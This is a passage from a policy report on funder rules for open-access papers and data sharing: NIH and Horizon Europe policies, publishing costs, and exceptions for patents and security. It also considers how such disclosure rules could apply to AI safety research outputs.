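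The best-supported finding is that requiring deposit works much better than requesting it. The evidence comes from one funder, but the change was large and quick, and three years of encouragement had achieved very little. The case for linking deposit to progress reports is good, although no funder has tried this without also making deposit compulsory. The case for financial penalties is weaker. They probably helped at NIH and Wellcome, but Horizon 2020 did well with little visible use of them. The research overall is uneven. A review cited by Céspedes and colleagues found that many studies of mandates did not record how many papers were open before the mandate began.

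People who were not bound by the grant also did much to raise compliance rates for papers. Publishers uploaded manuscripts to PubMed Central, librarians checked contracts, and consortia bought open access for whole universities. Nobody has a comparable reason to upload a grantee's failed safety test. Unless the funder provides that help itself, compliance with a duty to disclose unpublished AI results will probably start well below the 80% or 90% that the most successful funders have reached for papers.

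## Data-sharing rules and what gets shared

Researchers share their data far less often than they make their papers free to read. Hamilton and colleagues combined 105 studies of sharing in medicine and health and estimated that 8% of papers from 2016 to 2021 declared their data public, but only 2% provided them (cited in Vorland, Chung and colleagues, 2026, *An assessment of data and code sharing in research*). The share of papers declaring public data grew over time, but the share providing them did not. NIH hopes that its data policy, in force since January 2023, will make sharing routine.

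### How the NIH policy works

NIH's data management and sharing policy covers all NIH-funded research that generates scientific data, whatever the size of the grant. Its 2003 predecessor applied only to applications for large awards. In the 2019 draft, NIH proposed to ask for plans only from applicants likely to be funded. Commenters pointed out that applicants couldn't budget for data sharing before planning it, so all applicants now submit a plan.

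The original plan was a narrative of about two pages with six elements, listed in guidance from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. Applicants described the data they would share, the software and code needed to use them, and the technical standards they would follow. They also named a repository, gave a timetable, explained any limits on access, and said who would check that the team followed the plan.

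NIH's programme staff assess the data-sharing plans. Many commenters wanted peer reviewers to do it, partly because that might persuade scientists to take sharing seriously, but NIH chose its own staff for consistency. Peer reviewers can comment on the proposed budget for data, but their comments do not affect the application's score, so a generous plan gives an applicant no advantage over an acceptable one.

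Grantees must follow their approved plan and share the data by publication or the end of the award, whichever comes first. Since October 2024, progress reports have included questions, described in NIH's *New Data Management and Sharing (DMS) Policy Questions in RPPR*, about each type of data in the plan. Grantees state whether they have generated and shared the data, in which repository and under what identifier. If they have fallen behind the plan, they explain how they will catch up.

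These questions resemble NIH's check on papers, which relies on reference numbers from PubMed Central. But while an official can spot a listed paper that has no number, they can't tell from the form that a grantee has left out a dataset.

If a grantee doesn't follow the data-sharing plan during the award, NIH can add special conditions or terminate the grant. After the award, it can consider the breach when the institution applies for more money. The final deadline for sharing data is the end of the award, when NIH has little or nothing left to withhold from that grant.

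NIH was slow to prepare for enforcement. When the policy took effect, GAO found that NIH had not finished the guidance its staff needed to evaluate plans and judge compliance, and had revised its timetable several times. Officials said they had concentrated on telling the public about the policy. NIH later showed the auditors guidance on compliance, and GAO recorded its recommendation as partially addressed. In an earlier review of 19 agencies, GAO found that 11 had not fully developed ways to make researchers comply with their public access rules.

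### From a two-page plan to a form

In February 2026, NIH (2026) announced that a short form would replace the narrative plan. Its staff had evaluated more than 1,100 plans and found most acceptable immediately or after minor revisions, but many were too long and contained irrelevant detail. Applicants must use the form for applications due on or after 25 May 2026. Most of its seven elements are yes-or-no questions, and the final version also allows "not applicable", according to Becker Medical Library's *Updated Resources for 2026 NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan Format*.

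Applicants state whether they will share as much data as is appropriate, share it on time, and keep it available for as long as the repository or journal requires. Anyone who answers no has up to 300 words to give a specific reason. A small table lists the expected types of data and a possible repository for each. The other questions are about participants' privacy and sharing genomic data.

MIT Libraries' *Changes Coming to NIH Data Management and Sharing Plans* points out that the form requires commitment more than explanation. NIH expects this to make compliance easier to monitor, and in one respect it should, because a plain "yes" to sharing on time is hard to reinterpret later. The commitment covers data behind preprints, conference papers and "other findings" as well as journal articles. NIH adds that leaving a type of data out of the table does not imply that the team won't share it.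 An unforeseen dataset is therefore less likely to fall outside the commitment than under the old format.

But this means officials cannot use the table as a checklist of what should exist. The form also no longer includes a question about software and code, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to copy the form for AI research.

In July, NIH extended the form to all active awards that generate scientific data, including those made under the 2003 policy, and announced the timetable in its *Implementation Update* (2026). Since 1 October 2026, grantees can also change a plan without prior approval, such as by switching repositories or postponing sharing, and notify NIH in the next annual report. This saves paperwork, but NIH may not learn of a delay until months after the team has decided on it. NIH calls the form a pilot and will evaluate it over the following year. It maintains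 in *2026 Pilot Data Management and Sharing Plan Format Available* (2026) that the underlying policy has not changed.

NIH now also expects researchers to include the funding source and personal identifiers for senior staff in the public description of each dataset they deposit, according to NC State University Libraries' *National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy*. If researchers do this consistently, anyone could search a repository for the datasets that a particular grant produced, which would help outsiders check on grantees.

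No published study appears to have compared NIH plans with what grantees later deposited, and European evidence is only a partial substitute. The Swiss National Science Foundation approved more than 70% of plans without revision in the first two years of its policy, according to SNSF's *Open research data*. The foundation sent plans back mainly when researchers offered data only on request, as an attachment to a paper or on a website. A funder can therefore reject weak promises before a project starts, but the approval rate measures only how well researchers write plans. In Finland, *From Intentions to Practice* compared plans from Tampere University with researchers' answers to a follow-up survey, and called for planning tools that make it easier to track and verify whether plans are carried out.

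### The European plan and the FAIR standard

Horizon Europe kept the data management plan from Horizon 2020, whose grantees had to write one within six months of starting and update it as the work progressed. Grantees writing a plan at that stage know more about their data than NIH applicants do, but the funder has already committed the money. Horizon Europe's grantees must open their data unless they can justify an exception, while NIH asks for "maximum appropriate sharing", which leaves more room to argue about what is appropriate. In *Experience of Horizon 2020 grant winners reveals progress and areas needing improvement*, Spichtinger concluded from a survey of 108 people who managed Horizon 2020 plans that research teams were making progress, though the learning curve was sometimes steep.

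Horizon Europe requires grantees to follow the FAIR principles, published in 2016, while NIH only encourages this. The principles call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Findable data have a permanent identifier and a description that search tools can index. Accessible data can be retrieved through that identifier, though users may have to apply for access first. Interoperable data use formats and terms that other people's software can process. Reusable data come with a licence and enough information about their origin for others to use them properly.

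Data can be FAIR without being open. Patient records that researchers must apply to see can meet all four principles, while an unlabelled spreadsheet on a public website may meet hardly any.

The FAIR principles are general guidance, so a funder that wants to enforce them needs a more precise test. In *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?*, Samuel and Mietchen (2026) used F-UJI, an automated tool that applies 16 measures to the web page describing a dataset. They selected links to relatively well-run repositories, yet the 192,672 assessments of secure web links averaged only 30 out of 100. Because the tool assesses the web page, a low score may reflect a thin description more than poor data, and a high score does not prove that the files are complete.

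### Statements in 6.9 million papers

Samuel and Mietchen's main study covers 6.9 million biomedical papers from 2011 to 2025, all from the part of PubMed Central that permits reuse. They looked for data availability statements, which tell readers whether and where they can get the data. The share of papers with a statement rose from about 2% to 68%.

Many of these statements do not lead directly to any data. In 2025, 173,474 papers (28% of those with a statement) offered data on request, and 94,697 (15%) named a repository.

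Samuel and Mietchen scored each paper from 0 to 10, based on what its text offers. The table shows five of their nine categories, which together cover 84% of the 2025 papers. Where a category has a range of scores, a paper gains extra points for details such as a licence or permanent identifier.

| What the paper offers | Score | Share of papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that names a repository | 8–10 | 10.5% |
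| No statement, but a database reference number in the text | 6–7 | 21.3% |
| A statement that the data are open, without a location | 4–6 | 23.5% |
| A statement that the data are available on request | 1 | 19.3% |
| No statement, reference number or supplementary files | 0 | 9.6% |

The average score fell from 4.5 in 2011–2015 to just under 4.0 in 2017–2025. Samuel and Mietchen conclude that more authors now write statements but that the quality of sharing has declined.

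Part of that decline may come from the scoring method. Their software found database reference numbers in 75% to 80% of papers throughout the period. They think this is probably an overestimate, because the software can mistake gene names for database codes. A paper without a statement gets six points for such a match. If its authors add a sentence offering the data on request, the paper gets one point, even though they are sharing as much as before. The growth in "on request" statements is therefore better established than the decline in quality.

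The average score of NIH-funded papers fell by 0.25 points after the 2023 policy. The average fell by 0.37 points for papers funded by the National Science Foundation after its own 2023 policy, and by almost 0.6 for those funded by Britain's Medical Research Council after its 2018 policy. Samuel and Mietchen warn that these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a policy, because scores were falling across the literature. Whether NIH's fall counts for or against its policy depends on whether similar papers from other funders fell by more or less over the same years. The study does not make that comparison for funders.

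The NIH policy covers only applications submitted from 25 January 2023, so many of the NIH-funded papers published by 2025 must have come from older grants. The fall in their score is therefore poor evidence that the policy failed, though there is no sign yet that it succeeded.

### What happens when someone asks for the data

Mirko Gabelica and colleagues tested "on request" statements by asking for the data. They examined more than 3,500 papers and contacted the authors behind nearly 1,800 who had offered to share data on reasonable request. They received data in 6.8% of cases, or about 120, as Vorland and colleagues report. The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022) lists obstacles including a lack of consent or ethical approval to share, authors who had left the project or institution, and data that had gone missing.

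Other researchers obtained data more often, but many of their requests still failed. *Research Data in Scientific Publications* (Yang and Colavizza, 2025) cites success rates of 27% to 59%, depending on field and place, from a 2021 study by Tedersoo and colleagues, and 44% from a 2018 study by Stodden and colleagues. Samuel and Mietchen cite a 2025 study by Hussey, which found that authors honoured fewer than one in five requests. These studies covered different fields, so they don't give a single expected rate, but even at the top of Tedersoo's range about four in ten requests failed.

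Samuel and Mietchen cite a study by Vines and colleagues, who found that the odds of a dataset still being available fall by about 17% for each year after publication. At that rate, a dataset that starts with a 50% chance of being available would have about a 13% chance after ten years, since its odds would fall from 1 to 1 to about 0.16 to 1 (0.83 to the power of ten).

Depositing data in a repository works much better than promising to send them. Vorland and colleagues checked 400 papers from NIH-funded centres for research on ageing, published between 2017 and 2022, before the new policy could have affected them. Half had no data statement. In another 195, the authors claimed their data were public, and the researchers found data for 63% of those papers. The rate was 90% where the authors pointed to a repository but 40% where they pointed to supplementary files.

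When authors stated that the data were in the paper, Vorland and colleagues never found the individual measurements there. Some authors may have thought that summary tables counted as data, or used a stock phrase to get through review. One paper linked to a website whose address had expired and now led to lewd advertising. The true rate of usable sharing is probably lower than these figures, because the researchers checked only that some raw data were present, not that they were complete.

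Clinical researchers share even less. *Data Sharing for Pediatric Clinical Trials* examined 213 papers on NIH-funded trials in children. Of these, 62 declared that data were available, but for 43 of the 62, readers had to ask the authors. Only seven papers (3.3% of the total) gave ready access to data on individual participants. Children's medical records are sensitive, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean that researchers were unwilling to share.

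Journals have had little success when they only encourage data sharing. *Data accessibility in the chemical sciences* found that three-quarters of the guidelines at a group of organic chemistry journals recommended a specialist repository, but authors chose to deposit data in a public repository for only four articles, fewer than 2%. Almost all the other deposits came from one publisher, the American Chemical Society, which uploads authors' supporting files automatically. NIH's voluntary policy for papers had similarly little effect.

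### Why data are harder to police than papers

A funder can count the datasets that grantees deposit, but it rarely knows how many they should have deposited, so it cannot easily calculate a compliance rate like those for papers. A journal publishes each paper as a single document, whereas the data behind it may be one spreadsheet or thousands of images, and an outsider often cannot tell whether something is missing without repeating the analysis.

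Preparing data also takes far more work than uploading a manuscript, because someone has to clean the files, label the variables and explain how the team collected the data. NIH lets grantees budget for staff time and repository fees, but they must spend the money before the award ends, even if the repository will hold the data for many years. Universities face extra costs too. *Investigating the Roles and Responsibilities of Institutional Signing Officials*, a survey of the people who approve grant paperwork, found that many researchers deposit the same data in both an NIH-funded repository and their university's own. The grant typically pays to store only one of the two copies.

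Privacy can be a legitimate reason for researchers to withhold data, but an outside official will find it hard to judge whether it applies. Participants may never have agreed to sharing, and removing their names does not always prevent identification. In Samuel and Mietchen's study, papers with both an ethics statement and a data statement scored 3.4 on average, compared with 4.3 for papers with neither.

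Researchers also worry about being scooped by a rival who publishes a finding first. A team that has spent three years collecting data may plan several papers from them, but NIH expects it to release the data behind the first paper as soon as that paper appears. Yang and Colavizza list reluctance to give up control among the main barriers to sharing, along with a lack of time, money and incentives.

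There is some evidence that the fear is exaggerated. Yang and Colavizza cite two studies of data sharing. In one, of 10,555 papers on gene activity, those with shared data received 9% more citations. In the other, of more than 7,000 projects funded by NIH and the National Science Foundation, projects that archived their data produced a median of ten papers, compared with five for the others. But large, well-funded teams are likely both to publish more and to have someone who can prepare the data, so sharing may not have caused the difference.

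### Code, test questions, model weights and transcripts

AI researchers may share more readily than medical researchers. Cao and colleagues studied 1.1 million computer science, physics and mathematics papers published on arXiv between 2011 and 2021. Yang and Colavizza report that a growing number of these papers linked to data or methods, increasingly on a few sites such as GitHub, which hosts code. In Samuel and Mietchen's biomedical collection, only 1.6% of papers mentioned shared code in their data statements, though the method used probably missed some.

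A link to code does not guarantee that anyone can use it. In earlier work on biomedical papers, Samuel and Mietchen found that many shared notebooks (files that combine code with its results) failed to run again. Authors can also change or delete a GitHub page after publication. A funder that wants others to repeat a safety experiment would need a fixed copy of the code in a repository, with a record of the software versions it depends on. It would also have to ask for code explicitly, since a data rule can easily leave it out, as NIH's new form does.

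Evaluation datasets fit existing data rules more easily, because a set of test questions is a file that a team can deposit and label. *Journal research data policies in materials science* proposes a minimum standard that would suit them. Authors would deposit all the data needed to reproduce their main claims, with a permanent identifier and a licence, and the journal's referees would confirm that the files were there. An official could make the same check in a few minutes without understanding the research. Published test questions lose value, so the funder might have to let a deposit stay closed for a time.

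It is debatable whether model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, count as scientific data under NIH's definition. If a team trains its own model to test a safeguard, other researchers may need the weights to check the result, because training the model again could be too expensive.

Storage can also be a problem. Researchers at NC State University can deposit up to 50 gigabytes free in Dryad, a general repository, but there is now a fee for larger datasets. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A team that modifies an existing open model could sometimes save space by depositing only the changes.

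Transcripts, the records of what a model was asked and how it answered, are the raw data of many safety tests. If a team reports that a model refused 94% of dangerous requests, readers need the transcripts to see whether the team counted vague or half-helpful answers as refusals. Without a clear rule, the team could publish a table of percentages and state that all its data are in the paper, as some of the ageing researchers did. Transcripts of real users' conversations raise the same privacy problems as medical records, but transcripts of artificial test questions usually do not.

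Sharing data early matters more for transcripts than for most data. A team that tests a company's closed model has no weights to release, and the company may later change or withdraw the model. Nobody could then repeat the test. If the team had agreed to share its transcripts only on request and then lost them, no evidence for the result would remain.

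## Publishing costs and how publishers responded

Sharing data mainly takes researchers' time. American agencies expected free access to papers to be even less of a burden, because an author can upload the accepted manuscript to a repository without paying anyone. Since the agencies ended the embargo, this free option has become harder to use.

### How free deposit came to carry a fee

Under the old embargo, subscriptions paid for new articles, and neither the author nor the agency had to pay to make the manuscript free a year later. Because publishers now expect to lose subscribers, almost all the commercial publishers GAO interviewed plan to offer federally funded authors only options with an article processing charge. Agencies let grantees pay reasonable charges from their grants, so the agencies end up paying much of the cost.

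Officials at several agencies told GAO that researchers could still comply for free by depositing the accepted manuscript. But a journal must first accept the paper, and the journal can refuse to publish it without a charge.

In *Ready to Publish?*, Shaw (2026), a librarian at Northwestern University, describes three options for medical researchers there. They can pay to publish in the journal they prefer, publish there for free under an embargo and break the funder's rule, or look for another journal. Charges reach $12,850 a paper, and journals that allow immediate free deposit are "relatively uncommon".

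Only one commercial publisher still allows free deposit. A representative of the company thought it was large enough for libraries to keep subscribing but too small to affect the wider market, and expected it to start charging if bigger publishers also allowed free deposit.

NIH does not let grantees use grant money to pay a fee for the deposit itself. But according to NC State University Libraries, the American Chemical Society indicated in February 2026 that NIH had agreed to allow the society's "article development charges". If that is right, a ban on deposit fees may do little to stop publishers from charging the same authors for something else.

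### GAO's estimate of up to $1 billion a year

OSTP reported in 2024 that, among the top 100 journals for federally funded research, the average publishing charge was about $3,025 in fully open-access journals and $4,072 in hybrid journals. GAO used these averages to estimate what nine agencies spend. In 2024, 30% of the papers these agencies funded appeared in fully open-access journals and another 16% were paid articles in hybrid journals. The remaining 54% carried no such charge.

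| Scenario | Estimated spending per year |
|---|---|
| 2024, as papers were actually published | $295 million |
| 2024, if the other 54% had appeared in fully open-access journals | $607 million |
| 2024, if the other 54% had been paid articles in hybrid journals | $715 million |
| 2026 to 2030, in 2024 dollars | $582 million to $937 million |

For the forecast, GAO assumed that every paper would carry a charge and that the split between fully open-access and hybrid journals would stay about the same. It used the lowest and highest yearly paper counts in recent data as its range, and based the growth in charges on the price lists of six large publishers. It left out the discounts and waivers that many universities negotiate because it had no data on them.

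The $937 million should therefore be treated as a high estimate. It also includes about $295 million that the agencies were already spending, so the added cost of ending the embargo would be lower. Even the full amount would be less than half a percent of the $195.7 billion that the federal government put into research and development in fiscal year 2024. The cost may be harder for a single laboratory to absorb, since five hybrid articles at the average price would take more than $20,000 from a grant.

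Most of the projected increase comes from more authors having to pay. Between 2019 and 2023, the six publishers raised their average charge by 29.6% in fully open-access journals (10.2% after inflation) and 18.8% in hybrid journals (1.0% after inflation). Publishers may have room to lower prices. GAO cites a 2020 study that put the average cost of publishing an open-access article at about $770, although selective journals also have to pay for handling papers they reject.

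*NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds* (Twenter, 2026) gives a narrower estimate. That sum would pay for about 34,000 articles at OSTP's average price for fully open-access journals, fewer than half of the 80,000 papers NIH has estimated its grants produce each year. The actual cost depends heavily on how many authors find a journal that lets them deposit their papers for free.

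### The dispute over who has to pay

GAO concluded that researchers currently have "no practical way" to deposit a peer-reviewed paper without incurring a charge. SPARC (2026) called this inaccurate and accused GAO of treating the commercial publishers' business model as permanent. SPARC argued that researchers review each other's papers unpaid and publishers only coordinate the work. Many learned societies and university presses support public access without charging authors. Overlay journals, which organise peer review for papers already in a repository, offer another route. SPARC wants agencies to put some of the money they would otherwise spend on charges into such alternatives.

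Christopher Steven Marcum, who helped write the 2022 memo as a White House official, made a similar complaint in Science's *U.S. agencies aren’t ready for the rising cost of making research papers* (2026). He said the government had no responsibility to "prop up a particular business model".

The publishers' association STM argues in *GAO releases long-awaited report on public access costs* that publishing is worth paying for and that federal budgets need to cover the cost of public access. Learned societies have the most to lose. In one survey cited by GAO, nearly half of responding societies relied on publishing for more than 50% of their budget. One society told GAO it would have to more than double its charges to manage without subscriptions.

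Neither side has shown how immediate deposit affects subscriptions. Publishers predict cancellations, but they have a financial interest in being believed. SPARC points out that the government's licence lets an agency post a manuscript for free, but an early-career researcher may need the prestige of a journal that insists on a charge. GAO's account of the choices authors have now therefore seems more accurate. SPARC has the better argument about the longer term, because publishers have little reason to offer cheaper options if agencies pay whatever journals ask.

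Charges also reward publishers for accepting more papers. In 2021 a large American publisher bought a company with more than 200 open-access journals for $298 million. It later found that fraudulent guest editors had let in papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers or places on author lists. It retracted over 11,000 papers and closed 19 journals. SPARC blames the charges for this, while GAO says it is unclear whether the spread of open-access journals has led to new paper-mill activity.

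### Limits on what grants can pay

In July 2025, the month its zero-embargo rule took effect, NIH asked for comments on five ways to limit publishing costs. The table applies them to a $500,000 grant that produces four hybrid articles at the average charge, for a total of $16,288. NIH offered the dollar amounts and the percentage in its options only as examples.

| Option | What the grant could pay |
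|---|---|
| No publishing costs | Nothing |
| Up to $2,000 per paper | $8,000 |
| Up to $2,000 per paper, or $3,000 if the journal pays its peer reviewers | $8,000 to $12,000 |
| Up to 0.8% of the award | $4,000 |
| Limits on both the price per paper and the share of the award | $4,000 |

All five would leave at least $4,288 for someone else to pay, unless publishers lowered their prices or authors chose cheaper journals. A limit set as a share of the award is hardest on teams that publish many papers, because the same amount has to cover all of them. *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy* (Ryus and Melnick, 2026) warns that unless someone deals with the charges, the policy may widen access for readers while creating barriers for researchers who cannot afford to publish.

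NIH received more than 900 comments. It had announced that a cap would begin in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. In December 2025 an official told GAO that the agency aimed to develop a final policy during 2026. NIH does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

In May, the White House budget office (OMB, 2026) proposed government-wide grant rules with a stricter limit. The rules would bar grantees from charging publication costs to a grant unless a statute expressly requires the spending or the agency approves it in advance, case by case. OMB argues that publishing often serves professional or reputational interests more than the aims of the award. According to SPARC, a general duty to make results public would not count as approval. A grantee could therefore be required to make a paper free immediately without being able to use the grant to pay the journal's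 charge.

Congress has blocked OMB's proposed grants rule for now. The biologists' association AIBS reports in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that the National Science Foundation has removed the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal from its draft guidance, but that other agencies are still moving to adopt parts of the proposal.

Authors can avoid the charge by posting preprints, which is free. On 3 December 2026, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced that the agency would soon propose requiring all the researchers it supports to share their results as preprints (Newsroom America, *NIH to Propose Draft Policy Requiring Preprint Sharing of Federally Funded Research*, 2026). He pointed out that journals publish many submitted manuscripts late or not at all. Such a rule would cover some papers that journals reject, but not experiments that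 nobody writes up. Researchers would still have to deposit accepted manuscripts, as they do now.

### What happened to the Plan S deals

European funders tried to manage the same costs through transformative agreements, which are contracts that combine subscriptions with open-access publishing. The aim was to redirect money universities already spent on subscriptions, so that their total spending would not rise.

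American universities have signed such contracts too, with mixed results. One large university system gets discounts of around 15% from some major publishers, and some of its contracts waive charges entirely. One university library with such contracts told GAO that it was spending more than when it paid only for subscriptions.

In Europe, hybrid publishing grew among Plan S funders, which increased the double payments that critics call double dipping. cOAlition S had planned to end its support for transformative agreements after 2024. GAO reports that at the start of 2025 the coalition also stopped letting the researchers it funds pay charges to hybrid journals, and gave double dipping as a reason. Universities can still sign transformative agreements with their own money.

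The contracts also favour large publishers. A small publisher told GAO that each negotiation can take six months to a year, and that it has seven people working on such contracts for 2,500 to 3,000 institutional customers. The five largest publishers increased their share of articles from 39% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, although GAO notes that nobody has confirmed open access as the cause. The European experience suggests that a funder should settle what it will pay for and at what price before its money becomes part of the publishers' normal income.

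### What disclosure would cost in AI research

AI safety researchers could avoid most of these charges, because posting papers on arXiv is free and many AI papers appear at conferences that have no article processing charge. However, conferences commonly require at least one author to register, and travel can cost more than registration. OMB's proposed rule would let grantees charge conference attendance to a grant only if the agency expressly approved it and wrote it into the award terms.

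The larger cost of a disclosure duty would probably be the staff time needed to document experiments, clean code and label transcripts. There appear to be no public figures on how long this takes in AI safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher costs £10,000 a month, including overheads, and spends one month preparing a project's materials for release. That £10,000 is about three times the average hybrid charge, but only around 2% of an average Alignment Project grant of £450,000. It would be 20% of the smallest grants, which are £50,000. The month would also take up between a sixth and a quarter of a project lasting four to six months.

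NIH asks applicants to estimate the cost of preparing and curating their data. NC State University Libraries point applicants to forecasting tools from the National Institute of Mental Health's data archive and from OpenAIRE. These tools were not built for AI evaluations, so a funder would have to collect its own figures, perhaps by asking its first grantees to record their hours.

Checking results before release would cost extra. A reviewer might have to look for personal information, a partner's trade secrets or instructions that an attacker could use. Journals rely on unpaid peer reviewers, but a funder could not count on volunteers to check hazardous material quickly and keep it confidential. NIH's example limits allow an extra $1,000 per paper when a journal pays its reviewers, which is a rough guide to the price of ordinary peer review. A security check of thousands of transcripts could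 cost much more. Software might do some of the initial screening. One open-access publisher told GAO that its AI tool already checks every submitted manuscript for problems such as plagiarism and conflicts of interest.

A company that gives a grantee access to an unreleased model could drive up costs much as a publisher can, because the grantee cannot do the work without that access. The company might not charge a fee, but it could insist on reviewing every paper and dataset before release. The university would then spend staff time answering the company's questions, and the grant might run out before the review was finished.

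## Exceptions for security, hazardous results and commercial interests

Rules that require open access to publicly funded research also let grantees withhold some of it. The grantee often makes the first decision about whether an exception applies, so the effect of these exceptions depends heavily on whether the grantee has to give a reason and whether anyone checks it.

### Commercial interests and patents

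Horizon Europe's rule for data is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The European Commission's grant agreement lets a grantee refuse open access if it would go against the grantee's legitimate interests, such as plans to sell a product, or conflict with other constraints, in particular the EU's competitive interests. The grantee decides whether an exception applies and gives its reasons in the data management plan. The agreement sets no limit on how long the data can stay closed.

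The exception lets a grantee keep data closed, but the grantee must still deposit them in a trusted repository and publish a description that lists the authors, the date of deposit and any embargo. The grantee can leave details out of the description to protect its legitimate interests, but outsiders should usually be able to see that a closed dataset exists. The clause on papers has no commercial exception, so a grantee that wants to keep a finding secret has to leave it out of its papers.

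The same agreement obliges grantees to protect valuable results, for instance with a patent, where "protection is possible and justified". A grantee that withholds a finding while it applies for a patent may be postponing its duty to share results in order to meet this one.

NIH asks for as much data sharing as is consistent with "privacy, security, informed consent, and proprietary issues", a phrase quoted in University of Rochester Medical Center's *What data needs to be shared under the DMS Policy?* (2023). The medical informatics association AMIA lists reasons that NIH accepts for limiting access:

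- participants' consent does not allow sharing, or limits it
- sharing would endanger participants' privacy or safety, and the available protections are not enough
- a law or official policy explicitly prohibits disclosure
- an existing or anticipated agreement with another party restricts it
- nobody can digitise the data with reasonable effort

NIH generally doesn't accept a dataset's small size, low expected use or the lack of a suitable repository as reasons to limit sharing, according to Harvard Medical School's *Can I make my data available only upon request?*. Applicants should use their data-sharing plans to describe any limits they foresee, as UC Merced's *FAQ* explains. The policy also allows temporary restrictions such as embargoes and periods of exclusive use, according to the OECD, but NIH's usual deadline for sharing still applies.

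Accepting agreements with other parties as a reason to withhold data could cause trouble in AI research. A university could negotiate a confidentiality agreement with an AI company, then cite it as the reason for withholding its test transcripts. NIH staff could question this when they assess the plan, but if the agreement is only anticipated, they would have no text to examine.

Small companies have had more generous terms. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Data Sharing*, NIH's earlier data policy let companies with grants from a federal small-business programme withhold their data for four years after the award ended, and NIH needed their permission to release it sooner. Most AI models stay in use for less than four years.

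Patents can also delay disclosure. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own the inventions they make with federal money. It also allows agencies to withhold information about an invention for a "reasonable time" so that the owner can apply for a patent. Under the standard federal terms, an institution must report an invention to the agency within two months of the inventor telling its patent staff. It then usually has two years to decide whether to keep ownership and another year to file for a patent. Researchers can publish before these patent deadlines.

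American law allows inventors to apply for a patent up to a year after publishing. Many other countries don't, so a university that wants patents abroad has to file before publishing. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so a patent eventually reveals the invention, while a company can keep a trade secret indefinitely. A short delay for a patent application is therefore easier to justify than an open-ended exception for commercial interests.

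### Security and hazardous research

For security-sensitive information, Horizon Europe moves the decision on disclosure from the grantee to the funder. Under the regulation that set up the programme, applicants assess their own proposals for security issues where appropriate, and the Commission scrutinises proposals that raise any. If this scrutiny leads to a recommendation to restrict disclosure, the grantee needs the funder's written approval before releasing the information. If the project involves EU classified information, a guide in the grant agreement sets out how to handle it, and the restrictions last until the information is declassified.

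This system works well for foreseeable hazards, but less well when a project that looked harmless at the start produces a way to defeat a common safeguard.

In the United States, the basic rule comes from the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a directive usually called NSDD-189, which President Reagan signed that September. Intelligence agencies had worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting research from American universities. But a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, had concluded that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss of technology. In its announcement (Reagan Library, 1985), the White House presented the directive as an answer to "widespread concern" that controls could restrain the exchange of scientific information.

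NSDD-189 covers "fundamental research", which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. These results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and agencies should use classification when national security requires control. Each agency must decide whether to classify the work before it makes an award, and must periodically review its grants to see whether that decision should change. It cannot restrict how grantees conduct or report unclassified research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

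That last phrase leaves room for other controls, such as export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

The definition also excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so a university study of AI safeguards would normally qualify as fundamental research but a company's private tests of its own product would not. If a university gives a company the right to block publication, the project may fall outside the definition and lose the directive's protection.

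The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for the most hazardous biology, namely "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ or toxin more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. The policy is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

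Before applying for money, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project falls or might fall under the ban. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the institution weighs the risks. A new independent review body then advises the funding agency, if possible within 90 days. The review body can also audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is not hazardous. If a statement is false, the researcher and the institution can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

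The policy also covers projects that turn out to meet its definition of dangerous research only after they have begun. The lead researcher must halt such a project immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

The policy is less definite about publication. A project's risk plan can include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript, along with other "information sharing management". Journals "should consider" creating their own review procedures. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or confidential business information. The policy does not explain how these measures fit with NSDD-189, which bars agencies from restricting the reporting of unclassified research unless a statute allows it. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue their own rules, so there is no record yet of how they apply the policy.

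Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. Under the policy, the White House will monitor the use of AI in biology but not ban it (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). A team could therefore use federal money to test whether an AI model can design a dangerous virus, as long as nobody makes the virus. A funder of AI safety research would have little reason to ban such tests, since it pays for them in order to find hazards, but it still has to decide what happens to the results.

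| Rule | Who decides | When | How long results stay closed | Record or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe, commercial interests in data | Grantee | In its data plan, during the project | No limit | Grantee gives reasons in the plan |
| Horizon Europe, security | Commission or its funding agency | Before sensitive work starts, then when the grantee asks to release something | Until approval or declassification | Written approval |
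| NIH data policy | Applicant proposes, NIH staff approve | With the application; later changes possible | Depends on the plan | Applicant gives reasons in the plan |
| Bayh-Dole Act | Grantee decides whether to patent; agency decides whether to withhold its own information | After the grantee reports an invention | A "reasonable time" for filing | Report to the agency |
| NSDD-189 | Funding agency | Before the award and at periodic reviews | Until declassification | Standard classification procedures |
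| Biological research policy | Researcher and institution first, then the agency on the review body's advice | Before the award, with yearly checks | No set period | Audits, and a yearly public report without sensitive details |

### How often European projects opted out

The best figures on the use of such exceptions come from Horizon 2020. Between 2014 and 2016, the Commission ran an open data pilot in selected "core areas" of the programme, where projects had to open the data behind their papers unless they opted out. Spichtinger and Siren report in *The Development of Research Data Management Policies in Horizon 2020* that 35% opted out. The main reason was intellectual property, followed by privacy and then the expectation that the project would not produce any data. Security was a permitted reason but not one of the top three.

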